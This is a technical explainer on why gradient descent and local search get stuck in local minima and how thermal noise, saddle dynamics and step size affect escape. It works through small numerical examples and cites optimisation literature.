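# Why local minima trap gradient descent and local search, and how thermal fluctuations help escape them

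## Local minima, barriers and temperature

Optimisation means looking for the input that makes some number as small as possible. The number might be the error of a statistical model on its data, the length of a delivery route or the energy of a folded molecule. There are usually too many inputs to check one by one, so most methods start somewhere and improve step by step. Gradient descent shifts continuous variables a little in the direction in which the number falls fastest. Local search makes small changes to a discrete arrangement, such as the order of stops on a route, and keeps a change if it helps. Either method can get stuck at a local minimum, a point with nothing better close by, even when a much better point exists elsewhere. Random fluctuations can help the search escape by sometimes pushing it to a worse point. Much of the vocabulary comes from physicists and chemists, who worked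 out how such fluctuations carry molecules from one stable state to another decades before anyone tried them on optimisation problems.

### The objective and its minima

The objective is the number that the search has to reduce, called the loss in model training and often the energy in physical or combinatorial problems. Kirkpatrick (1984), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, treated the objective as the energy of an imaginary physical system whose low-energy states are the near-optimal solutions. Below, f(x) is the value of the objective at x, where x may be a list of real numbers or a discrete configuration such as a tour through a set of cities.

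At a global minimum, f takes its lowest value. At a local minimum, f is no higher than at any nearby point. In a continuous problem, nearby points are those within some small distance. In a discrete problem, they are the configurations that a single move can reach, called the neighbourhood, and the designer of the search chooses what counts as a move. In Kirkpatrick's work on the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest tour through a list of cities), the basic move reverses a stretch of the tour. A different move would change each tour's neighbours and so could change which tours are local minima, but the shortest tour would stay the same.

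One small function will serve as the running example:

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.2x

Without the last term, the function would have two equally deep wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump of height 1 between them. Adding 0.2x makes the left well lower than the right. The slope, 4x³ − 4x + 0.2, is zero at three points.

| Point | x | f(x) | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | −1.024 | −0.202 | 8.59 |
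| Barrier top | 0.050 | 1.005 | −3.97 |
| Local minimum | 0.974 | 0.197 | 7.38 |

The basin of attraction of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which noiseless descent reaches it. In the example, the barrier top at x = 0.050 separates the two basins. Descent in very small steps ends at 0.974 from any starting point to the right of the barrier top, and at −1.024 from any point to the left. At x = 1.5 the objective is 1.86, well above the barrier top, but descent from there still ends in the worse well because both are on the same side of the barrier. *Ultrametric organization of energy landscapes on random Erdős–Rényi graphs* (2026) also distinguishes a minimum's basin from the connected low-energy region around it on discrete landscapes. A configuration can belong to the basin but lie outside that region because its own energy is too high.

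### Barrier height

The only path along the line from 0.974 to −1.024 crosses a peak, so a search must climb from f = 0.197 to f = 1.005, a barrier of about 0.81. In the other direction, the barrier is about 1.21.

With two or more variables there are infinitely many routes, and the barrier has to refer to the best of them. Take a path, note the highest value of f along it, and then look for the path whose highest value is as low as possible. The barrier height is that lowest achievable peak less the value at the start:

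barrier from a to b = (minimum over paths from a to b of the maximum of f along the path) − f(a)

Neither the length of the path nor the peaks on either side of it matter. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, calls the min-max level the communication height between two minima, and calls the point where the best path reaches that level the relevant saddle.

A saddle point is a point of zero gradient from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. Berglund notes that, except in special cases, the relevant saddle has exactly one falling direction. If the objective fell in a second direction too, the path could bend that way and cross at a lower level, so it would not have been the best path. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measure how sharply the objective curves in each direction. At this saddle, one eigenvalue is negative and the rest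 are positive.

Adding a second variable to the running example gives f(x) + y², which has its saddle at x = 0.050, y = 0, with Hessian eigenvalues −3.97 and 2. A path that crosses the ridge at y = 0.5 must climb to at least 1.255, compared with 1.005 at the saddle. In the one-variable version, the barrier top is a local maximum because there is no second direction in which the function rises.

Taking the minimum over paths matters in practice because the obvious path can climb higher than necessary. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) illustrates this on a two-variable landscape by comparing the straight line between two minima with three paths from a path-finding algorithm, all of which run through a low valley between two neighbouring maxima. When a function has many variables, nobody can try every path, so the peak along the best path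 found is only an upper bound on the true barrier.

### The same definition on a discrete problem

The definition of a barrier doesn't require calculus, so it also applies to discrete problems. There, a path is a sequence of configurations, each a neighbour of the one before, and the maximum is taken over the configurations in that sequence. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) defines paths for both discrete and continuous spaces before it introduces saddle points.

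Number partitioning gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to split a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. The energy is the difference between the sums, and a move transfers one number to the other group. For the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, the best split is 7 and 8 against 4, 5 and 6, with a difference of zero. The split of 6 and 8 against 4, 5 and 7 is a local minimum because its difference is 2 and the five possible moves lead to differences of 6, 8, 12, 14 and 18.

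Swapping the 6 and the 7 would remove the imbalance, but that takes two moves, and after the first the difference is 12 or 14, depending on which number was moved. A longer route has a lower peak difference.

| Move | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 8 | 4, 5, 7 | 2 |
| 4 goes to A | 4, 6, 8 | 5, 7 | 6 |
| 6 goes to B | 4, 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 7 goes to A | 4, 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 8 |
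| 4 goes to B | 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6 | 0 |

Moving the 4 to the other side and later back lowers the peak difference from 12 to 8. No route can have a lower peak, because the last move must reach the even split from one of its neighbours. Moving one number n to the other side of an even split creates a difference of 2n, so every neighbour has a difference of at least 8 here. The barrier height is therefore 8 − 2 = 6.

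*Phase transition and landscape statistics of the number partitioning problem* uses this min-max formula. It assigns each local minimum the smallest barrier separating it from any configuration of strictly lower energy. This barrier is the depth of the local minimum, which is 6 in the partitioning example and 0.81 for the right-hand well of the running example. A global minimum has no depth in this sense because no configuration has lower energy.

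Sources differ on which climb to measure. *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025) uses the rise from a minimum to its lowest connecting saddle, whether or not the far side is any lower. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, follow the probabilist Bruce Hajek and measure the climb needed to reach a global minimum. For the right-hand well of the running example, all of these measures give 0.81 because there is only one other well. On a landscape with many wells, they can give different values. For example, a shallow well next to a slightly higher one is easy to leave, but moving to that neighbour brings no improvement.

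Barriers can be found without trying every path, which is impractical even on fairly small discrete problems. The method lists all the configurations in order of energy and adds them one at a time from the lowest, like water rising over the landscape. A configuration with no neighbour already added is a local minimum and starts a new pool. A configuration that touches two separate pools joins them, and its energy is the saddle energy between the two. Recording the mergers produces a barrier tree, with the local minima as its leaves and the saddles as its branching points. Ties in energy need some care because, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* points out, the saddle between two minima may then no longer be unique. The method has to list every configuration, and splitting N numbers into two labelled groups gives 2^N of them, so it yields exact barriers only for small N.

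*Landscaper* (2026) applies a related construction to the loss landscapes of neural networks. It draws a bar for each local minimum, with length equal to the rise in loss needed to escape it. Many short bars indicate a rough surface with many shallow minima, while a long bar indicates a deep minimum.

### Temperature and the Boltzmann distribution

The temperature T is the strength of the random fluctuations, in the same units as the objective. Physicists normally convert degrees to energy with Boltzmann's constant, but this report sets the constant to 1, as Kramers (1940) did in *Brownian Motion in a Field of Force and the Diffusion Model*. In the running example, a temperature of 0.1 therefore means fluctuations about an eighth as large as the barrier of 0.81.

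For continuous variables the standard model of a noisy search is Langevin dynamics:

dx = −∇f dt + √(2T) dW

The term with ∇f, the gradient, is ordinary gradient descent in continuous time. The dW term adds an independent Gaussian kick at every instant, and at T = 0 only the descent remains. On discrete problems, the Metropolis rule adds similar randomness by accepting some moves that raise the energy, and more of them when T is high.

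Suppose the temperature stays fixed and the search runs for a very long time. The share of time it spends around each point then approaches the Boltzmann distribution,

p(x) = exp(−f(x)/T) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Some writers, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis among them, call it the Gibbs distribution.) For Langevin dynamics Berglund requires that f be smooth and grow fast enough at infinity, which the running example does. Each increase of T in the objective cuts the probability density by a factor of e, about 2.7. At high temperature the differences between good and bad points hardly count. As T falls towards zero, the distribution piles up on the global minima.

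In the running example the two minima differ in height by 0.40, and the ratios follow directly from the formula.

| T | Density at the global minimum ÷ density at the local minimum | Density at the local minimum ÷ density at the barrier top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 10 million |

These figures compare single points, but the time a search spends in a well depends on the weight of the whole well. The lower well is slightly narrower than the upper one (its second derivative is 8.59 against 7.38), so it holds a little less weight than the ratio at the two minima suggests. At T = 0.1, this reduces the factor from 55 to about 50, and a search that runs long enough spends about 98% of its time in the lower well, wherever it started.

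The Boltzmann distribution does not determine how long the search must run to approach it. Suppose a narrow spike were added to f at x = 0.05, tall enough to raise the barrier from 0.81 to 5. Both wells would keep their shape and the ratio of 50 would hardly change, but the search would take far longer to cross. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) proved that their sampling method approaches the Boltzmann distribution, but noted that the proof does not specify how rapidly.

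As Kramers described, when the barrier is large compared with T, particles settle into a Boltzmann distribution inside their own well long before an appreciable number have escaped. A search that starts at 0.974 with T = 0.1 will therefore look settled for a long time, with steady averages and ordinary fluctuations, before it first visits the well where it will eventually spend 98% of its time.

The table also shows that lowering the temperature has a drawback. Going from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the preference for the global minimum from about 7 to about 3,000, but it also cuts the probability of being at the barrier top, which every crossing has to pass, by a factor of nearly 200,000 relative to the local minimum. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out this difficulty with simply running a search at a very low fixed temperature, which can take excessively long to reach equilibrium.

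### Where the picture came from

The barrier picture began in chemistry. *Reaction rate theory* (Pollak and Talkner, 2005) traces it to Svante Arrhenius, who in 1889 studied how temperature affects how fast acids break down sugar. Arrhenius credited the exponential form of the rate law to Jacobus van 't Hoff, and explained it by supposing that only a small "activated" share of the sugar is ready to react at any moment. In 1940 Kramers modelled a reaction as a particle in a potential hole that escapes over a barrier through Brownian motion, the random jostling by surrounding molecules. Metropolis and colleagues introduced Boltzmann weights to computer simulation in 1953. Their first results were for 224 rigid particles, where a move either leaves the energy unchanged or makes it infinite, so temperature dropped out of the acceptance rule. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick,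 Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) applied the Metropolis method to computer design and to travelling salesman problems with up to several thousand cities. They named their approach after annealing, the slow cooling of a heated solid, and lowered the temperature step by step during the search.

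## How gradient descent gets stuck on a continuous loss

Gradient descent without noise only goes downhill, so it cannot make the climb of 0.81 that separates the worse well of the running example from the better one. With very small steps, the method follows the gradient flow, dx/dt = −∇f. By the chain rule, the loss along the path changes at the rate

df/dt = ∇f · dx/dt = −‖∇f‖²

The loss falls whenever the gradient isn't zero, because the square of the gradient is then positive. Once a search on the right-hand side has dropped below f = 1.005, it can't reach the other well, because every path there has to rise back to that level.

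Even a search that starts above that level, such as at x = 1.5, doesn't cross, because it would first have to pass x = 0.974, where the slope is zero and movement stops. With more variables, a path could go around a minimum, and the saddles then determine where the basins end. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) plot the basins of a two-variable test function with three minima and two saddles in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*. The flow paths that run into the saddles form two curves, which divide the plane into three basins, one for each minimum.

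### Finite steps

In practice, gradient descent moves in jumps, x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t), where η is the step size. A jump can overshoot, so the guarantee needs a condition. Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds ℓ anywhere along the way. The descent lemma, as Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) give it in *Self-Stabilization*, then bounds the loss after one step:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇f(x_t)‖²

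The loss must fall whenever η is below 2/ℓ, unless the gradient is already zero. In the running example, the curvature between 0.5 and the local minimum never exceeds 7.38, so any step size below 0.271 meets the condition there. These are the first steps from x = 0.5 with η = 0.1:

| Step | x | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.663 | −1.300 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.490 | −1.320 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.328 | −1.078 |
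| 3 | 0.870 | 0.233 | −0.647 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.203 | −0.274 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.198 | −0.088 |

The lemma guarantees that the first step lowers the loss by at least 0.107, and the step actually lowers it by 0.173. Close to the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining distance by about 1 − 0.1 × 7.38 = 0.26, so the search soon practically stops. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, and the slope at 0.974 gives no information about the deeper well two units to the left.

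A gradient descent step can lower the loss and still leave its basin. From x = 1.9, where the slope is 20.04, a step with η = 0.1 lands at −0.104. The loss drops from 7.19 to 0.96, but the search has jumped over both the local minimum and the barrier top. Step sizes below 1/ℓ prevent such jumps, provided ℓ bounds the curvature over the whole region (at 1.9 the curvature is already 39). Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that with such step sizes, two different points never land on the same point. Because the step is also continuous, it keeps points on a line in order, so nothing that starts to the right of the barrier top can end up to its left.

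### Why saddles rarely hold a search

The gradient also vanishes at saddles and maxima, so the descent argument alone allows a search to stop there too. Standard theory guarantees that gradient descent reaches a point with gradient no larger than ε within ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps, where f* is the lowest value of f. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. But Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* that this analysis cannot distinguish a saddle from a minimum.

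The difference appears after a small push. Near a stationary point, a displacement δ along a Hessian direction with eigenvalue λ changes at the rate −λδ, so after time t it has become δ·exp(−λt). At a minimum every λ is positive and the displacement dies away. At a saddle at least one direction has a negative λ, and there the displacement grows like δ·exp(|λ|t). It reaches order one after a time of about

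ln(1/δ) / |λ|

At the barrier top of the running example, |λ| is 3.97, so a push of one millionth grows to order one in about 3.5 time units, or about 41 steps with η = 0.1. A push a million times smaller takes twice as long. At the local minimum, a small push shrinks by a factor of about 1,600 in one time unit. To escape, a single push would have to move the search from 0.974 past 0.050. Smaller random kicks can add up to a crossing, but the wait grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the temperature.

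A search can still converge to a saddle from certain starting points. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at the origin. A search that starts with y exactly zero moves along the x-axis into the saddle. From any other point near the axis, y moves away from zero and the search avoids the saddle. The axis has no area, so a random start has probability zero of lying on it.

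Their theorem extends this to general functions with strict saddles, which are saddles where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. If f is twice continuously differentiable, the step size is below 1/ℓ (with ℓ now also bounding the size of negative eigenvalues) and the starting point is drawn from a probability density, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. Near the saddle, points that never leave its neighbourhood must lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so the surface has zero volume. Running gradient descent backwards from that surface gives the starting points that lead to it. These also have zero volume, because each backward step keeps the volume at zero and so does combining all the steps. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several related methods and counts local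 maxima as strict saddles, so it also covers the one-dimensional barrier top.

The limit on the step size is largely unnecessary. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every fixed step size, however large. They also built a function for which one step size fails. It has a saddle at the origin and equals half the squared distance from the origin outside a circle of radius 2. With a step size of exactly 1, gradient descent moves from any point outside the circle to the saddle in one step, but changing the step size slightly prevents this.

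In some problems, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, so a search only needs to avoid saddles. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists several, including matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and phase retrieval. In the running example, the theorem guarantees only that a random start ends in one of the two wells and doesn't determine which one.

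### How long a saddle can delay the search

Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes. By the formula ln(1/δ)/|λ|, a long delay requires an extremely small δ, which a random start is unlikely to produce. However, Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent can itself make δ that small by passing a chain of saddles.

Their function has d variables and leads the search past d saddles in turn. Near the first, the loss is −γx₁² + Lx₂², with L larger than γ. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2ηγ and x₂ by 1 − 2ηL, so x₂ keeps shrinking until the search escapes along x₁. The search can leave the second saddle only along x₂, which is now tiny, so leaving takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as it did at the first. The same happens at each later saddle. The proof uses L = e and γ = 1, which makes the ratio about 3.7. Its lower bound on the number of steps to get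 past the last saddle is then about 190 for five variables, 136,000 for ten and 69 billion for twenty.

The starting points are drawn uniformly at random from a cube, so the delay doesn't depend on picking an unusual one. But the minima all lie outside the cube, and Du and colleagues left open whether descent can be as slow when the starting region contains a minimum. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, found exponential delays with only two variables. These are worst cases, and they are little help in estimating how often practical losses contain such chains.

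Jin and colleagues' perturbed gradient descent removes the delay by adding a little randomness. It runs as usual until the gradient is small, then jumps to a random point in a small ball around the current one and continues with ordinary steps. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, the algorithm stops and returns the point where it was before the jump. Otherwise it continues, waiting at least that number of steps between jumps.

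The proof concerns the part of the ball from which descent would still get stuck, which Jin and colleagues compare to a thin pancake. This region may be bent, and its exact shape is unknown, but two points a short distance apart along the escape direction cannot both lie in it, so a random push almost always misses it. With d variables, a random push of length r has a component of only about r/√d along any one direction, but this lengthens the wait only slightly because the wait depends on the logarithm of δ. For a million variables, it adds ln(1,000)/|λ|, or 1.7 time units at the curvature of the example's barrier top.

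The resulting bound on the number of steps is the standard bound multiplied by the fourth power of a logarithm that includes d. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a corresponding result for descent with noisy gradients, where the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Simulations on Du and colleagues' function with five and ten variables agree with the theory. The time plain descent spent at each saddle grew by a roughly fixed factor from one saddle to the next, while perturbed descent spent about the same time at each.

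In the running example, when perturbed descent reaches 0.974, it makes its small push, slides back and returns 0.974. This counts as a success, because the algorithm is designed to find a local minimum.

### Degenerate saddles

All of these guarantees depend on a negative eigenvalue. Some saddles have none, and the loss near them falls more slowly than the square of the distance from the saddle. Musat and Boumal give the example f(x) = x³. Its slope and second derivative are both zero at x = 0, and lower values lie to the left. With small enough steps, descent from anywhere in an interval to the right of zero converges to 0, so the set of bad starts here has positive length.

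A push to the left starts a very slow escape. The flow is dx/dt = −3x², so a displacement of δ takes about 1/(3δ) time units to grow to order one. A push of one millionth takes about 330,000 time units, compared with 3.5 at the barrier top of the running example. More generally, if the loss falls only as the k-th power of the distance, with k above 2, the escape time grows as 1/δ^(k−2). Jin and colleagues' algorithm may return such a point, because its stopping guarantee excludes only clearly negative curvature.

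*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in tree tensor networks, a simplified model of neural networks, learning parity (whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones). Near one half-learned saddle point, the loss can fall no faster than the distance from that point raised to the power n/2 + 1. For 16 bits the power is 9, so by the rule above, gradient descent pushed a distance δ from the saddle would need a time of order 1/δ⁷ or more to escape. Furman and colleagues suggest that such saddles, rather than bad minima, may make the hardest targets difficult to learn, though their result on minima holds only under certain conditions.

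### Steps too large for the minimum

Gradient descent has one way out of a minimum without any noise, which is to take steps too large for the minimum's curvature. Near a minimum x* with curvature h, one step changes the distance to

x_{t+1} − x* = (1 − ηh)(x_t − x*)

If η exceeds 2/h, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With several variables, the limit is 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, known as the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a quadratic bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Descent converges with a step size of 0.09 and diverges with 0.11. Musat and Boumal's general theorem covers any stationary point where a step magnifies some displacement, so it also implies that descent from a random start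 almost never converges to a minimum sharper than 2/η.

In the running example, the global minimum loses its stability at η = 0.233 and the local minimum at 0.271.

| Step size | Factor at the global minimum | Factor at the local minimum | Stable minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | both |
| 0.25 | −1.15 | −0.85 | only the worse one |
| 0.4 | −2.43 | −1.95 | neither |

Large steps keep gradient descent from settling in sharp minima, even when those minima are the better ones. With a step size of 0.25, descent can settle in the worse well but not in the better one, which is sharper. A search that starts at x = −1 with this step size stays in the better well but ends up jumping back and forth between −1.134 and −0.860, on either side of the global minimum. With a step size of 0.4, a search can leave the better well. From x = −0.8 it moves to −1.341 and then to 0.291, while the loss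 rises from −0.03 to 0.37 and then to 0.90. It is then in the worse well and never returns to the better one.

### Training at the edge of stability

The limit 2/η strongly affects the training of neural networks, where the curvature changes as training proceeds. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the exact gradient over all the training data at each step. The sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η. The oscillations that classical theory predicts at that point did begin to grow, but training did not break down. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but kept decreasing over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new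 limit.

Avoiding the regime would take many more training steps. For one standard image classifier, a VGG network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness along the gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size small enough to remain stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

Damian and colleagues explained why the oscillations stay bounded. Let x be the size of the swing along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their simplified equations are

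x_{t+1} ≈ −(1 + ηy_t)x_t

y_{t+1} ≈ y_t + η(α − ½βx_t²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While y is positive, the swing grows, and once it exceeds √(2α/β), the x² term outweighs α and the sharpness begins to fall. When y turns negative, the swing shrinks and the cycle starts again. The x² term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which the usual quadratic approximation leaves out.

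The running example shows a simple version of this effect. With η = 0.25, the limit on curvature is 8, but the curvature at the global minimum is 8.59. The outer wall of the well is steeper than the inner one, so the midpoint of the jumps shifts inwards from −1.024 to −0.997, where the curvature is 7.92, just under the limit.

Because the loss can rise from one step to the next, the descent argument applies to a smoothed path rather than to single steps. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for this path, with the oscillations averaged out, and finds that it predicts the long-term course of training on a variety of networks. The loss along the smoothed path falls steadily, and the oscillations add a fluctuating amount to it. The derivation is informal, and the paper does not explain why the sharpness tends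 to rise.

*Rod Flow* (2026) models the steady phase that follows a turbulent arrival at the edge of stability, and *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the spikes in the loss. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η limit from a function of two consecutive points on the path. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the drift towards lower sharpness affects some groups of training examples more than others, depending partly on how closely a group's gradient aligns with the gradient of the sharpness.

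The limit also depends on the training method. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is now the share carried over. At β = 0.9 that is 3.8/η, so training with the same step size stays stable at minima almost twice as sharp. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the effect of momentum on the limit varies with minibatch size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with small minibatches the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both tend to keep it lower.

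## How local search gets stuck on a discrete problem, and how the two cases differ

A discrete problem has no slope to follow, so a local search compares the current configuration with its neighbours, moves to a lower one if it can, and otherwise stops. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) describes how, in practice, people repeat this from as many random starting points as time allows and keep the best result.

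When several neighbours are lower, the search needs a rule for choosing among them. First improvement takes the first lower neighbour it finds, while best improvement checks every neighbour and takes the lowest. The rule can determine where the search ends, as the number partitioning example shows. Suppose the search starts with 6 in one group and 4, 5, 7 and 8 in the other, a difference of 18.

| Rule | Numbers that change sides | Differences along the way |
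|---|---|---|
| Best improvement | 8 | 18, 2 (stuck) |
| First improvement, trying small numbers first | 4, then 5 | 18, 10, 0 |

Best improvement makes the move that reduces the difference most, and here it ends in the local minimum with 6 and 8 on one side. It does better from other starting points. With 6, 7 and 8 on one side and 4 and 5 on the other, it moves the 6 and reaches a difference of zero in one move, while a first-improvement search that tries large numbers first moves the 8 and gets stuck at a difference of 4.

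### Plateaus and larger neighbourhoods

That last split, 6 and 7 against 4, 5 and 8, has a neighbour with the same energy, because moving the 4 across leaves the difference at 4. Every other move from either split raises the difference. The two splits form a plateau, a connected group of configurations with equal energy. A search that accepts only strict improvements stops at whichever split it reaches first, while one that accepts ties can move the 4 back and forth forever. Accepting ties can still help, because some plateaus have an exit to a lower-energy configuration. Tabu search reduces the risk of going in circles by keeping a list of recent changes and forbidding moves that reverse them.

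Both splits are local minima. There are four among the 16 ways to split the five numbers, with differences of 0, 2, 4 and 4. If a move can shift up to two numbers at once, only the global minimum remains. Exchanging the 6 and the 7 reduces the split with a difference of 2 to zero, and a suitable exchange does the same for each split with a difference of 4. However, each configuration then has 15 neighbours to check instead of 5. Wayne (2005) notes in *Local Search* that the number of neighbours grows as n^k when a move can change up to k of n items. For 1,000 items, that means 1,000 neighbours for k = 1, about 500,000 for k = 2 and about 167 million for k = 3.

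Brian Kernighan and Shen Lin found a way to look further ahead with less computation. Their method makes the best available change even if it raises the energy, locks the changed item, and repeats until it has changed every item once. It then returns to the best configuration in this chain of changes. This can carry a search over a small barrier without randomness, but each choice is greedy, so the chain may miss the changes that lead out of the minimum. From the partition with a difference of 2, the first four changes give differences of 6, 6, 4 and 12, and the fifth restores the original split with the sides exchanged.

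### A high barrier in front of a small gain

An independent set is a set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The task is to find the largest one, so the energy is minus the number of vertices in the set. A move adds or deletes one vertex.

A complete bipartite graph with sides of n and n + 1 vertices has an edge between every pair of vertices on opposite sides and no edges within a side. An independent set can therefore contain vertices from only one side, and the largest is the whole larger side.

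The set of all n vertices on the smaller side is a local minimum. The search cannot add a vertex from the larger side, because each of those has an edge to every vertex already in the set. It can only delete vertices, which raises the energy. To reach the larger side, it must delete all n vertices before it can add the first new one, so the energy climbs from −n to 0, a barrier of n. The larger side has only one more vertex than the smaller. *Metastability of hard-core dynamics on bipartite graphs* (den Hollander, Nardi and Taati, 2017) uses complete bipartite graphs as its most pronounced example of a long-lived trap. At a fixed low temperature, the time needed to leave the trap grows exponentially with n.

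The height of the barrier around a trap does not determine the trap's quality, as three graphs show. The first two adapt Wayne's examples for the complementary problem of touching every edge with as few vertices as possible.

| Graph | Local minimum | Its size | Largest set | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 100 outer vertices | the centre alone | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Ring of 300 vertices | every third vertex | 100 | 150 | 1 |
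| Complete bipartite, sides of 100 and 101 | the smaller side | 100 | 101 | 100 |

In the star, deleting the centre frees all the outer vertices. In the ring, deleting one vertex makes room for the two beside it, and repeating this at every second vertex of the original set leads to the optimum. A search that can exchange one vertex for two would avoid both traps. According to *Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), checking all such exchanges takes time up to the size of the set times the square of the largest number of edges at any vertex. These exchanges don't help in the complete bipartite graph, because the smallest single move from the smaller side to a better set must change all 201 vertices.

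A high barrier does not always make the optimum hard to find. If the search starts from the empty set and adds vertices at random, the first vertex determines the side, and it belongs to the larger side with probability 101/201. The probability that twenty restarts all fail is less than one in a million. *Time Lower Bounds for the Metropolis Process and Simulated Annealing* (Chen, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about two equal sides, where a noisy search takes exponentially long to settle into its Boltzmann distribution but finds an optimal set quickly at a suitable temperature.

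Restarts stop working when a problem contains many such choices. With 50 separate copies of the graph, a run from a random start reaches the optimum only if it picks the larger side in all 50, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. A typical run would pick correctly in about half of them and find around 5,025 of a possible 5,050 vertices. That is within half a percent of the optimum, so whether the trap matters depends on how important the last half percent is.

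### Descent can be slow without any trap

The search for an independent set reaches a local minimum quickly, because every improving move adds a vertex and the graph has a limited number of them. Johnson and colleagues point out that the same holds whenever the objective can take only a modest number of values. Weights can make that number much larger. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight, and a move transfers one vertex to the other group. If the weights are whole numbers, each improving move gains at least 1, but with 50-digit weights the search could still make something like 10⁵⁰ improvements.

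Any local optimum of Max-Cut contains at least half the total edge weight. At a local optimum, every vertex has at least as much edge weight going to the other group as to its own, since otherwise moving it would improve the cut. Adding this up over all vertices gives the bound. Wayne also describes limiting the number of moves by accepting only those that raise the weight of the cut by at least a fraction 2ε/n, where n is the number of vertices. The search then makes at most about (n/ε) log W moves, where W is the total weight, and the best cut has at most 2 + ε times the weight of the result, though the result may not be a true local optimum.

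Johnson and colleagues defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) to study how hard it is to find a true local optimum. A problem belongs to PLS if it has three algorithms whose running times grow only polynomially with the length of the input. The first produces a starting solution, the second computes the cost of any solution, and the third either returns a better neighbour or reports that none exists. The task is to find any local optimum, by any method, and not necessarily the one that a step-by-step search would reach.

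A small example from their paper shows why that freedom matters. Each true-or-false assignment to the variables of a logical formula represents a binary number. Its cost is 0 if it satisfies the formula and otherwise the number itself, and its only neighbour is the number one below it. From the all-true assignment, the search counts down until it meets a satisfying assignment or reaches zero. Predicting where it stops is NP-hard, because the answer shows whether the formula has a solution. But zero is always a local optimum, so finding some local optimum takes no search.

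Some problems in PLS seem to allow no such shortcut. A problem is PLS-complete if every problem in the class can be translated into it so that a local optimum of the translation yields one of the original. The first complete problem, FLIP, concerns a logic circuit whose output bits form a binary number. The solver must find an input for which changing any single bit would not lower that number. Schäffer and Yannakakis showed that Max-Cut with single moves is also PLS-complete, as *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) recounts. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) proves the same for k-means clustering when a move reassigns one data point. A fast algorithm for any of these problems would give one for every problem in PLS, but nobody has found one.

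PLS problems are nevertheless unlikely to be NP-hard. Anyone can quickly check a proposed local optimum by looking at its neighbours. If finding one were NP-hard, a list of such optima could serve as a short, checkable proof that a formula has no solution. NP would then equal co-NP, which few researchers expect.

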